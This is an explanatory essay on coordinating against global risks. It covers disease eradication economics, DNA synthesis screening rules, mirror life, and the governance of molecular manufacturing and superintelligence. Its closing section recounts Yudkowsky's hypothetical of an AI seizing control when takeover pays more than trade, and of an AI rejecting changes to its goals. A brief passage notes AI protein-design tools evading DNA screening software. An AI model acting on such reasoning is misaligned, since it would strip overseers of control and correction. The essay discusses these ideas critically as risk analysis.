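In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett explained why eradication is a weakest-link problem. It succeeds only if every country eliminates the disease, so the result depends on the place with the worst conditions. With ordinary disease control, by contrast, if one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to spend money on control themselves.

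The benefit of eradication is that everyone can stop vaccinating. The smallpox programme cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in all. Rich countries paid roughly a third. Barrett puts the worldwide benefit at $1.35 billion a year, which is worth $45 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. That is 450 times the $100 million of international funding and 150 times the programme's total cost.

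Whether countries cooperate to eradicate a disease depends on the costs and benefits to each. Suppose that eliminating the disease costs a country 8 units a year but benefits it by only 3 while the disease persists elsewhere, because it must keep vaccinating against imported cases. The benefit rises to 12 once every other country has eliminated it. No country would act alone, but each would act if it trusted the others to do the same, so cooperation requires assurance rather than force. Barrett calls this a coordination game.

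Now suppose that elimination costs 15 units in a country with few roads and a civil war. Its government would rather stay out even if every other country had finished, and its refusal would deprive each of the others of 9 units a year. Barrett calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which someone has to enforce participation. WHO has no power to do so, but the other countries could pay this one 4 units a year to take part and still be much better off.

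Smallpox was an easier case. India gained about as much from eradication as the United States did, at an extra cost of only about $17 million. India had tried to eliminate the disease alone and failed for lack of technical and managerial skills, so it needed help rather than persuasion. The United States saved about $150 million a year and would have profited even if it had paid all the international costs. Yet the campaign was often short of money, and Sweden and other donors had to make up the shortfall.

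### The unfinished polio campaign

In 1988, governments set out to eradicate polio, and when Barrett wrote, they expected to finish by about 2005. By late October 2026, Afghanistan had recorded 42 cases of wild polio that year, compared with 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, the only other country where wild polio is still endemic.

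Pakistan had reported six polio cases in 2026 by early October, five in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. It had held four nationwide vaccination campaigns that year, each aimed at tens of millions of children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Cases in a small area can therefore force a whole country, and to a lesser extent the whole world, to keep vaccinating.

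Foege's method works less well against polio because most infections go unnoticed. Only about one in 200 causes paralysis. If 200 people without immunity catch the virus, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is paralysed, so health workers also have to test sewage for the virus. Vaccination is harder too, because children need several doses and militants have killed vaccinators in both countries. In 2003 political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria halted vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and polio spread from there to previously polio-free countries.

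The oral vaccine adds a second weakest-link problem. It contains a live, weakened virus that can spread in poorly vaccinated communities and occasionally regain the ability to cause paralysis. Once the wild virus is gone, countries will therefore have to stop using the vaccine at the same time, because any country that continues could endanger the others.

### COVID-19 vaccines as parallel bets

The search for a COVID-19 vaccine was a best-shot problem, and in 2020 nobody knew which design would work. The US government's Operation Warp Speed backed six leading candidates, two using each of three technologies. It also paid companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so a failed candidate would waste money but not delay the others.

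If each of six vaccine candidates has a 30 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. The real candidates were not fully independent, because nearly all of the leading ones trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If the spike protein had been a poor target, most of them would have failed together.

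The spike protein proved a good target, and in November 2020 Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna announced that their vaccines were about 95 per cent effective. Other well-funded attempts failed or arrived late. Merck abandoned two candidates, and Sanofi and GSK lost about a year after their vaccine produced a weak immune response in older people. CureVac used mRNA, as the two successful companies did, but its vaccine was only about 48 per cent effective. A government that had backed only one experienced company could easily have chosen badly.

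Rich governments promised billions of dollars to several companies, combining central funding with competing designs. This avoided the shortage of attempts that Hirshleifer's theory predicts for best-shot tasks. Once a vaccine worked, the problem became making and distributing enough doses. People in low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

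### What can countries learn from one another's policies?

Before vaccines arrived, governments tried to slow COVID-19 in different ways. Sweden relied more on advice and less on compulsory closures than its neighbours, while New Zealand closed its border and eliminated the virus for long periods. Supporters of the distributed view value such variety because other countries can copy whatever works best, though those countries first need to know which differences in the results came from policy.

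The effect of government restrictions on Covid-19 deaths is difficult to establish. Governments tightened the rules when infections were rising, usually introduced several measures at once, and counted deaths in different ways. Countries also differed in age, crowding and when the virus arrived, and people changed their behaviour without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared American businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

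The modelling study best known for supporting lockdowns is vulnerable to this problem. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that restrictions had prevented about three million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Their model assumed that transmission changed only when governments introduced measures, so it attributed the effects of any precautions people were already taking to those measures. The evidence that transmission fell sharply is much stronger than the evidence for how much of the fall was due to rules rather than voluntary caution.

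Randomised trials avoid most of these difficulties but are limited to narrower questions. In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in randomly chosen villages, and symptomatic infections were about a tenth lower there than in other villages. Researchers cannot assign national lockdowns at random, and one country's outcome can depend on another's. In August 2021 a single infected traveller from Australia started the outbreak that ended New Zealand's elimination of the virus. Studies can show that reducing contact slows transmission and that early border closures helped some islands, but they cannot reliably rank whole national strategies.

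### Who screens orders for DNA?

Laboratories can now build genetic material from a digital sequence, which creates a danger beyond natural outbreaks. They usually order the material from specialised companies. According to IFP, the materials for one small viral genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. The same service helps researchers develop vaccines and treatments. A careful supplier therefore *screens* each order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is.

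IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. In 2009 some of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. An older IFP report, *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, puts the consortium's share at roughly 80 per cent of the industry. The consortium measures this share by production capacity, which overstates the protection, because a malicious customer needs only one careless company, however small.

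Screening DNA orders costs money and mostly benefits others, and a company that skips it can charge less or deliver faster. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack argues that under voluntary rules one supplier's failure can undermine the work of all the others. He runs a company that screens, so a law binding his competitors would help his business, but the argument does not depend on that. Several tests, most of them unpublished, found that determined buyers could obtain hazardous sequences, though there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

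IFP's essay disputes the weakest-link reading, arguing that partial screening can also deter attackers and lead the police to them. Its writers work for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on screening. They compare partial screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected.

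A simplified calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose a malicious buyer picks suppliers at random, screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and the buyer keeps trying until an order succeeds or the police intervene.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer's chance of success if police never act on refused orders | If police stop the buyer after half of refusals | If police stop the buyer after every refusal |
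|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

If nobody investigates refused orders, a patient buyer eventually succeeds, which is the weakest-link result. If the police investigate them, each additional supplier that screens reduces the danger. This supports IFP's target of 80 per cent, but the advantage disappears if buyers can tell which suppliers don't screen. The comparison with cars is also limited, because a city benefits if thefts fall by half, whereas a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could cause a pandemic.

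### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that replaced the 2024 US screening framework. Recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

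The earlier framework relied on suppliers' statements that they screened orders. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their screening tools with mock dangerous orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy, and a company that serves only them has little reason to screen. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two into a law that covers every supplier that sells in the United States or exports from it. Neither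 bill had become law when the White House policy appeared.

Three American scientists welcomed the policy or accepted the need for screening but pointed out gaps, according to 王's (2026) summary of reporting in *Science*, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that orders below the minimum length escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that benchtop machines already in use also escape it, and that organisms can be modified without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work.

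Certification also conflicts with secrecy. IFP warned in June against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use them to avoid those suppliers. But researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need some way to identify them. A law covering every supplier would reduce this problem, since a company's absence from the list would no longer suggest that it was free to skip screening.

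NIST will also maintain the official list of dangerous sequences and the method for adding to it, so an omission could affect every supplier. IFP cites a study in which AI protein-design tools altered dangerous sequences enough for screening software to miss them. The software's makers have since released fixes. Using several screening tools that work differently would give some protection, provided they don't all rely on the same list. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that new ways of assembling short pieces of DNA had made gene-length screening insufficient by itself.

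Other governments are moving in the same direction. The European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has made compulsory screening a priority. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP found an early example in Germany, where a company adopted a better screening tool so that customers could qualify for American research grants. This gives the United States some influence over foreign suppliers, but only those that want American customers.

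### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life on Earth mostly uses left-handed amino acids to make proteins and right-handed sugars to make DNA. A *mirror* bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the capability may be 10 to 30 years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They argued in a technical report that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and that natural predators might not keep them in check. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until they studied the danger. No mirror bacterium exists to test, so the case rests on what biologists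 know about ordinary cells and mirror molecules. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect people.

No government ordered the scientists to stop. The Mint opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits them with halting progress in a field many of them had been pursuing. That may overstate their effect, because work on individual mirror molecules continues and a complete mirror organism was still far off. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and most critics of mirror life want to keep that research legal. They still have to decide which research to restrict, since some tools for making mirror molecules would also help scientists build a mirror cell.

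By 2026 the discussion had moved beyond the original group. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news) reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning, the RAND Corporation proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want governments to ban or tightly restrict the research. No worldwide ban is in force.

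Voluntary restraint has a good chance of succeeding while only a few well-funded laboratories could attempt to make mirror bacteria, because these laboratories depend on colleagues and funders who know about the danger. It will become less reliable if the techniques become cheap. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most of his field considered this unacceptable. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. The punishment may deter others, but it came after the twins were born, and punishing someone after a mirror bacterium had begun to spread would not stop it.

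## Molecular manufacturing: one authority or many watchers

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous largely because it could copy itself. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that people might one day build machines that could do the same. He was writing about *molecular manufacturing*, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom. The technology does not exist, and scientists disagree about whether it ever could. But the people who expected it spent decades working out who should control it, and their proposals range from a central authority to a network of systems that monitor one another.

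### What its proponents expected

Open Philanthropy (2015), a foundation that consulted Drexler, describes molecular manufacturing as using arrays of tiny devices to guide the motion of reactive molecules. Much of what people now call nanotechnology is unrelated work on materials.

Researchers can already move single atoms with a special microscope, but a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them. At one atom per second, assembling a gram would take more than a quadrillion years. Proponents of molecular manufacturing therefore counted on machines that would build more machines. Jamais Cascio's *Revolution in a Box* (2006) is an interview with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small volunteer group. The group's founders expected that a person with one desktop *nanofactory* could build thousands more within a day, which would take about 12 doublings, or one every two hours.

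The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler answered that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such manufacturing would work. Chris Phoenix, one of the centre's founders, had been more confident in 2003, when he saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps in ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Nobody had built a nanofactory by 2013.

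The imagined technology was a hard test for both views. An atomic bomb needs uranium, but a nanofactory would need only common elements such as carbon. It would fit on a desk and could make medical equipment or weapons. Because no nanofactories existed, no owners, workers or armies had an interest in them. Writers could therefore design institutions from scratch, which made their proposals unusually detailed, but nobody could test the proposals.

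### Drexler's active shields

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones and reduce living things to dust within days. People who followed the subject called this the gray goo problem. Drexler concluded that society could not risk certain kinds of accident, and this is the first premise of the argument for concentrating control.

He did not think a ban would work. Ordinary biochemistry leads to molecular manufacturing in small, useful steps, so negotiators would have no obvious point at which to start the ban. Inspectors can find a reactor, but they could not be sure that no laboratory anywhere was close to a breakthrough. Enforcing a ban would mean conquering countries that had nuclear weapons, and the conqueror would then have to watch the whole world indefinitely and refrain from developing the technology itself.

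Drexler thought a balance of power was no safer, because falling a day behind could be fatal. If factories double every two hours, a country that starts a day early has 4,096 times as many as its rival, and keeps that advantage until it runs short of energy or materials. Even equally strong countries might not stay at peace. He compared them to two gunmen with their weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the threat by shooting first.

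His answer was the *active shield*, an automated or partly automated system designed to protect people without threatening anyone. He illustrated it with satellites that would shoot down missiles only when they detected a massive launch. Nobody could use them to attack or to blockade space, and their builders could design them so that they couldn't distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. They would protect both sides, as a sea or a mountain range once did. Shields against replicators would do a similar job on a much smaller scale.

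Drexler wanted the democracies to stay ahead in the technology while they built the shields, and to let other countries inspect the designs. He accepted that this would create a "concentration of power greater than any in history", which he hoped to restrain with open institutions, checks and balances. His strategy therefore relied on a dominant group of countries to build defences that would eventually operate without a military commander.

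The shields also alarmed some people who feared replicators. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned that the shields might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. In a reply quoted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006), he called one such defence "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". The novelist who wrote *Nano* found the concept "seemingly suicidal", according to Nanotechnology Now (2004), but admitted he had struggled to find an alternative. Their worry is reasonable, because a shield fast enough to stop a replicator that spreads in days would leave people little time to correct a false alarm.

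### The 2003 plan for a central authority

Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), they proposed making the factories safe enough to distribute widely. The tiny building machines would stay inside a much larger, self-contained factory. Software would restrict what people could design, but they could freely invent products within those limits. A central authority would administer the technology, and inventors would keep their intellectual property rights.

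The enclosed factory was a good answer to the risk of gray goo. Freitas reports that the centre calculated that a runaway replicator would have to move around, protect itself, carry its own complete blueprint, digest whatever chemicals it found, and turn them into copies of itself, all in one small package. A part taken out of a nanofactory would be inert. The centre therefore saw no risk of making gray goo by accident, although somebody might still make it on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that highly productive factories did not need free-living replicators, and that weapons were the greater concern.

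Some of the plan had appeared in an earlier book by Drexler and two co-authors. Its chapter on regulation, Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, proposes letting anyone make approved products, while researchers would build experimental devices only inside tiny sealed laboratories. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as wide as a device one micrometre across, which for a person would be like a wall about 17 kilometres thick. Researchers could work from another city, and only information would leave the laboratory. But a weapon design is also information, so the walls would give little protection once other people had unrestricted factories to build it.

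The table compares five of the dangers that Phoenix listed in 2003 with the parts of the plan that bear on them.

| Danger | Protection in the plan | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gray goo | The building machines cannot work outside the factory | Someone could build replicators deliberately |
| Crime and terrorism | Software restricts designs | People could combine permitted products into a weapon |
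| Microscopic spying devices | Software restricts designs | The authority could make them for itself |
| Arms race | One authority controls the technology | Powerful countries have to accept the authority |
| Black market in factories | People can get approved factories legally | Some people will want products that the authority forbids |

### Capture, black markets and rival factories

A central authority with this much power would attract people who wanted to misuse it. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* adds that criminals or hostile governments could threaten even honest officials. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson's warning that if a single power rules the world, its self-destruction could destroy civilisation. If one of several powers destroyed itself, the others might survive and take over its territory and resources.

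By 2006 the centre had become wary of concentrated control. Its founders told Cascio that no nation, bloc of nations or company should have a monopoly on the technology. They feared that rivals would attack a country that was about to get one. They thought even a worldwide dictatorship that kept the technology locked away would be unsafe, because its leaders might act insanely. They wanted to combine central rules with controls that emerged from society, but did not say how.

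Black markets in unrestricted nanofactories would be harder to contain than those for drugs. Police who seize 90 per cent of a drug shipment remove most of the harm, but if they seize 90 of 100 nanofactories, the owners of the other ten could replace the lost ones within hours. The centre thought governments could easily criminalise unrestricted manufacturing, but preventing it would mean denying people private factories everywhere, which it considered probably impossible and certainly oppressive.

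Independent development would bypass the authority. The centre thought that any country able to support a space programme could do substantial research on molecular manufacturing, and that someone might find a much easier method. The plan would therefore work best if the restricted factories came first and were good enough that few people wanted to develop their own. Military planners would still have a reason to try, because the restrictions would rule out the products they wanted most.

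Freitas argued that attempts to block all research would fail, and would slow the careful groups who might otherwise develop defences. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who noted that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later hit London. This is weak evidence, because the missiles arrived almost 70 years later and came from a large state programme, not from private inventors.

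Freitas's alternative was to ban only dangerous designs, such as replicators that can survive in the open. Engineers can make a replicator dependent on people by leaving out its blueprint and sending it each instruction from outside. They can also make it need an ingredient that it cannot find in nature, much as people need vitamins. Banning only dangerous designs gives inspectors something more specific to look for than banning the whole field, but they still need a way to detect violations.

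In the Cascio interview, the founders said there would be a substantial danger of disaster if just a thousand people or groups had the technology, and that it might not be much worse with a billion. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, a thousand holders make a disaster almost certain, so adding more hardly matters. But when *p* is one in a million, the risk rises from 0.1 per cent with a thousand holders to 63 per cent with a million. The formula does not include the additional defenders that wider access could produce.

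### Three ways to monitor everyone

More than a decade after the Phoenix-Treder plan, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, looked for a way to prevent attacks without a central authority. Peterson had co-written the earlier book that proposed approved products. The paper puts the most advanced molecular manufacturing decades away and treats biological weapons as a more urgent form of the same problem. Satellites can help detect nuclear weapons programmes, but a few people in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment might make a biological or molecular weapon. Detecting it would require the pervasive monitoring of a surveillance state, and existing surveillance already misses much of the illegal drug trade.

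Peterson and her colleagues compared three approaches:

- *Top-down surveillance*: officials watch everyone else. The paper expects this to lead to abuse.
- *Mutual transparency*: everyone can watch everyone, including the officials. The writer David Brin proposed this in *The Transparent Society* (1998). It could restrain abuse, but it would destroy privacy.
- *Confined monitoring*: automated systems collect information but reveal nothing to people unless it meets criteria that everyone agreed in advance.

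They preferred confined monitoring, although they expected it to be difficult to build. In a chapter of a later Foresight Institute book, they compare it to a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives. The dog alerts its handler to a bomb without revealing what else is in the bag. Some encryption methods similarly let a computer analyse data without decrypting it, and others let it prove that it followed a rule without disclosing what it found.

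The US National Security Agency tried a simpler version called ThinThread, which would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to link a person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections. This suggests that technical feasibility is not the main obstacle, because an agency that can build surveillance with such protections may prefer to build it without them.

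Mutual watching does not easily protect the private information that confined monitoring collects. Watchers can see when one of them attacks someone, but they may not notice if it secretly copies private information and sells it. The system also depends on its sensors, which an owner can deceive or damage. If it checks ten million laboratory procedures a day and wrongly reports one in a million, it will expose ten innocent people's work every day, or attack their equipment if it responds automatically.

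Peterson and colleagues therefore wanted many parties to run the monitors and check one another. If one monitor malfunctioned, the others would physically stop it. Anyone could examine the design, and all the parties would switch on the network together, so nobody would have to trust a single institution. This fits the paper's wider argument that civilisation already works as a kind of superintelligence serving many different purposes, and that people should strengthen it rather than replace it.

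### Who switches it on first?

Engineers could probably simulate a molecular machine well before anyone could build one. Drexler called work done in this interval *design-ahead*. In principle, countries could use the time to develop a shared defence, test it in simulation and agree on when to deploy it.

But Peterson and colleagues doubted that anyone would use the time well. Advance design brings every party close to deployment, and whoever deploys first could attack before the others are ready. Even countries that want peace might then attack out of fear. The paper calls this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and offers no simple solution.

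Suppose each of two countries values joint deployment at 10, striking first at 6 and suffering a first strike at 0. A country that waits can expect 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the other strikes, so it should wait only if *p* is below 40 per cent. If it regards being struck as far worse, say −50, that threshold falls to about 7 per cent. Both countries would much rather deploy together, but a small suspicion is enough to prevent it. Each also knows the other is making the same calculation, which adds to the suspicion.

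The failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy is a closer comparison than smallpox eradication. Eradication also depended on trust, but a country that trusted wrongly lost only some money and effort.

Publishing the design would let every country check that the network was defensive, but it would not show what a country was actually building. Foresight Institute concedes that a military power able to deploy a privacy-respecting network could also deploy an equally powerful one without such limits. Drexler's strategy of keeping the democracies ahead might discourage a race between equals, but everyone else would have to trust them. Simultaneous deployment would require a great deal of trust before the network was running, and less afterwards.

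### Would the network be an authority?

Peterson and colleagues state that the finished network would hold "an effective monopoly of force", which it would use to enforce what they call rules of voluntarism, meaning that people should interact by consent. A monopoly of force is the usual definition of a state, and here it would cover the world. The later Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover".

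The network would still be much less likely than a central authority to fall into the wrong hands, provided that the parties running it were independent. Suppose that a single authority has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. Now suppose that nine parties run the network, that each faces the same risk independently, and that any five can control the rest. The chance that at least five fall into the wrong hands is about 0.09 per cent, less than a hundredth of the risk with one authority.

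However, they would all have to follow the same rules and would probably share much of their software. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets an attacker control every monitor, the total risk rises to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Open design lets more people look for such a flaw, but finding it can take many years, as it did with the PHP flaws. Nine separately written versions of the software would also help, but, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, they would probably fail together more often than if their faults were independent.

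The rules would also have to be precise enough for machines to enforce. Whoever writes a rule against force would have to decide whether it covers pollution, a blockade or a parent restraining a child, and people disagree about such cases. The network would therefore need a precisely specified policy, as in the concentrated view, but many parties would enforce it. The internet has a similar structure, but a company that rejects its protocols only loses contact with other networks, whereas a country that rejected the shield's rules could face physical attack.

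Somebody would also need the power to change the rules. Requiring unanimous agreement would let any one party block the correction of a serious mistake, while majority rule would let the majority govern everyone else. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom counts a strong set of global norms as a singleton if it includes effective means of enforcement. By that standard, the finished network could be a singleton even though no single person or government controlled it. It would protect people from a corrupt ruler better than a central authority would, but it would not be much better at protecting them from harmful rules.

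### Cascio's four scenarios

The futurist Jamais Cascio separated two questions that people often combine in these debates. One is whether a central body or many people make the rules. The other is whether a society takes a *precautionary* approach, holding back a technology while its dangers are uncertain, or a *proactionary* one, using it and dealing with problems as they appear. The answers give four combinations. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* quotes his descriptions of the two in which many people make the rules, and earlier cases are examples of central control.

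| | Precautionary use | Proactionary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Central rules** | The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy | The wartime American project to build the bomb |
| **Distributed rules** | Cascio's "We Are As Gods, So We Might As Well Get Good At It" | Cascio's "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse" |

A central authority that fears a rival may speed up development, although arguments for central control sometimes assume that it will slow things down. The wartime bomb project shows that a central authority can be reckless, or at least rushed. People can also be cautious without one, as the scientists who called for an end to work on mirror bacteria were.

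Cascio gave his permissive, distributed scenario two names because he thought it could turn out well or badly. Widespread knowledge might help more people recognise and respond to accidents and attacks, or it might let one angry person cause immense destruction without warning. He leaned towards the hopeful version, but accepted that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet. His optimism therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether defenders can use open knowledge at least as quickly as attackers can.

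In the cautious version, people everywhere have access to the technology and use it first against problems such as hunger and extreme poverty. A knowledgeable public restrains both individuals who seek power and governments that try to take control. Cascio considered this the least likely of the four versions. Millions of strangers would have to show the same restraint as the small field involved in the call to avoid mirror life, whose members mostly knew one another.

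Cascio also helped write *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, a separate set of scenarios from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. It warns that a policy that looks robust in one future may be dangerous in another. For example, publishing the design of a defence could save lives if many laboratories can build it quickly, but could lead to deaths if one hostile government can build it first.

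## One AI with a specified goal, or many with different goals

Researchers who expect *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, disagree about who should control it, much as the nanotechnology writers did about their machines. Some want a single system with carefully chosen goals, while others want many systems that serve different people and keep one another in check. Most of the arguments date from before anyone was close to building such a system, so they rest on economics, history and reasoning about what a very capable machine would do.

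### Why Bostrom thought the world might need a singleton

A singleton, as Bostrom described it in *What is a Singleton?*, holds off every rival and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could defeat. People inside a singleton might still live in very different ways. A machine might enforce only a few background rules, such as a ban on attacking one's neighbours, and people might hardly notice it day to day.

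Bostrom considers a singleton mainly because several independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems. They may waste wealth on an arms race even if they never fight. They may race to settle space and burn up its resources on the way. One state or small elite may get a decisive technology first and keep the benefits for itself.

He also worried about evolution. Suppose two groups of settlers start with equal numbers. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on music, rest and friendship and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the second group makes up about 1 per cent of the total, although nobody has attacked it. A singleton could prevent this, for example by taxing expansion. But the example assumes that the second group insists on enjoying these things now. If it expanded at full speed and postponed them, it would keep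 up, so competition of this kind selects for patience more than for a lack of values.

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be dangerous. A badly governed country today loses people to emigration, picks up ideas from its neighbours and may fall to a rival. None of this could happen to a badly governed singleton, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent. Trying to create one by force could also start a terrible war.

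He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown over history from bands of hunters to nation states and alliances. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because large political units also split. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

### Yudkowsky's argument for a precise goal

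In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, which appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly improving itself to a superhuman level.

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that most possible goals leave out something essential to people. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything.

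The argument depends on how the parts of human value combine. If ten parts each add 10 points to a total of 100, leaving one out still gives 90. But if the parts multiply, a zero for one makes the total zero, however good the other nine are. Yudkowsky thought that several parts of human value, though not all, combine in this second way.

He did not expect the machine's intelligence to help. A machine built to make paperclips would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, so it would reject an interest in novelty because pursuing it would waste metal. He thought human boredom was a quirk of evolution. A machine needs to explore only until it finds a good method, and can then repeat it for ever.

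An AI with the wrong goal would also have a reason to take control. In the debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that alone had an overwhelming technology. He supposed that trading with people would be worth 10 to the AI and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000. He made up the numbers, but taking over would be the better choice for any AI that could win with little loss and take whatever it needed from people.

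Yudkowsky thought the obviously abhorrent future was the one with many AIs and no singleton. He argued that if the AIs could attack one another, they would all spend heavily on defence and deterrence. They would also race to grab resources, and he cited Hanson's own work on how competing colonists could use up the resources they found in space. Nobody could stop the owner of a remote star system from torturing the minds in his computers.

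He wanted some stable rules to hold everywhere, and if no AI could leap ahead, he would have accepted a central constitution under majority control instead of a single AI. The case for specifying a single AI's goal precisely also assumes that one AI will leap ahead and that nobody can correct it afterwards. If people could still change the goal, they would notice within days that the machine kept repeating itself, and could correct it.

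### Hanson's case for gradual and shared growth

Hanson doubted that any project could leap so far ahead. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to dominant in a week would have to double its capability about sixty times, or once every three hours, whereas the world economy takes roughly two decades to double. Yudkowsky replied that he had a slower start in mind. He expected an AI to need some years of work to reach a critical point, then to grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it mastered nanotechnology.

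Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

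The two men also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with different designs would store even the idea of an apple in incompatible ways, so each would have to learn everything for itself. Hanson answered that early designs always vary widely before commercial products converge on shared standards. He thought an AI would need a lot of accumulated human knowledge as well as a clever design.

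Later developments fit Hanson's expectations better on this point. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, many companies use versions of the same basic design, and developers can train one model on another's answers. This doesn't rule out a sudden leap later, for example once AI systems do most of the research on their successors.

Hanson's other main objection was that talk of sole control can be self-fulfilling. Any new technology produces winners and losers, and people can treat it as a *total war*, in which each side assumes the other wants complete victory. They then stop sharing and trading, and the assumption comes true. A team that says its AI will take over the world gives others a reason to attack it first, even if its plan could never have worked.

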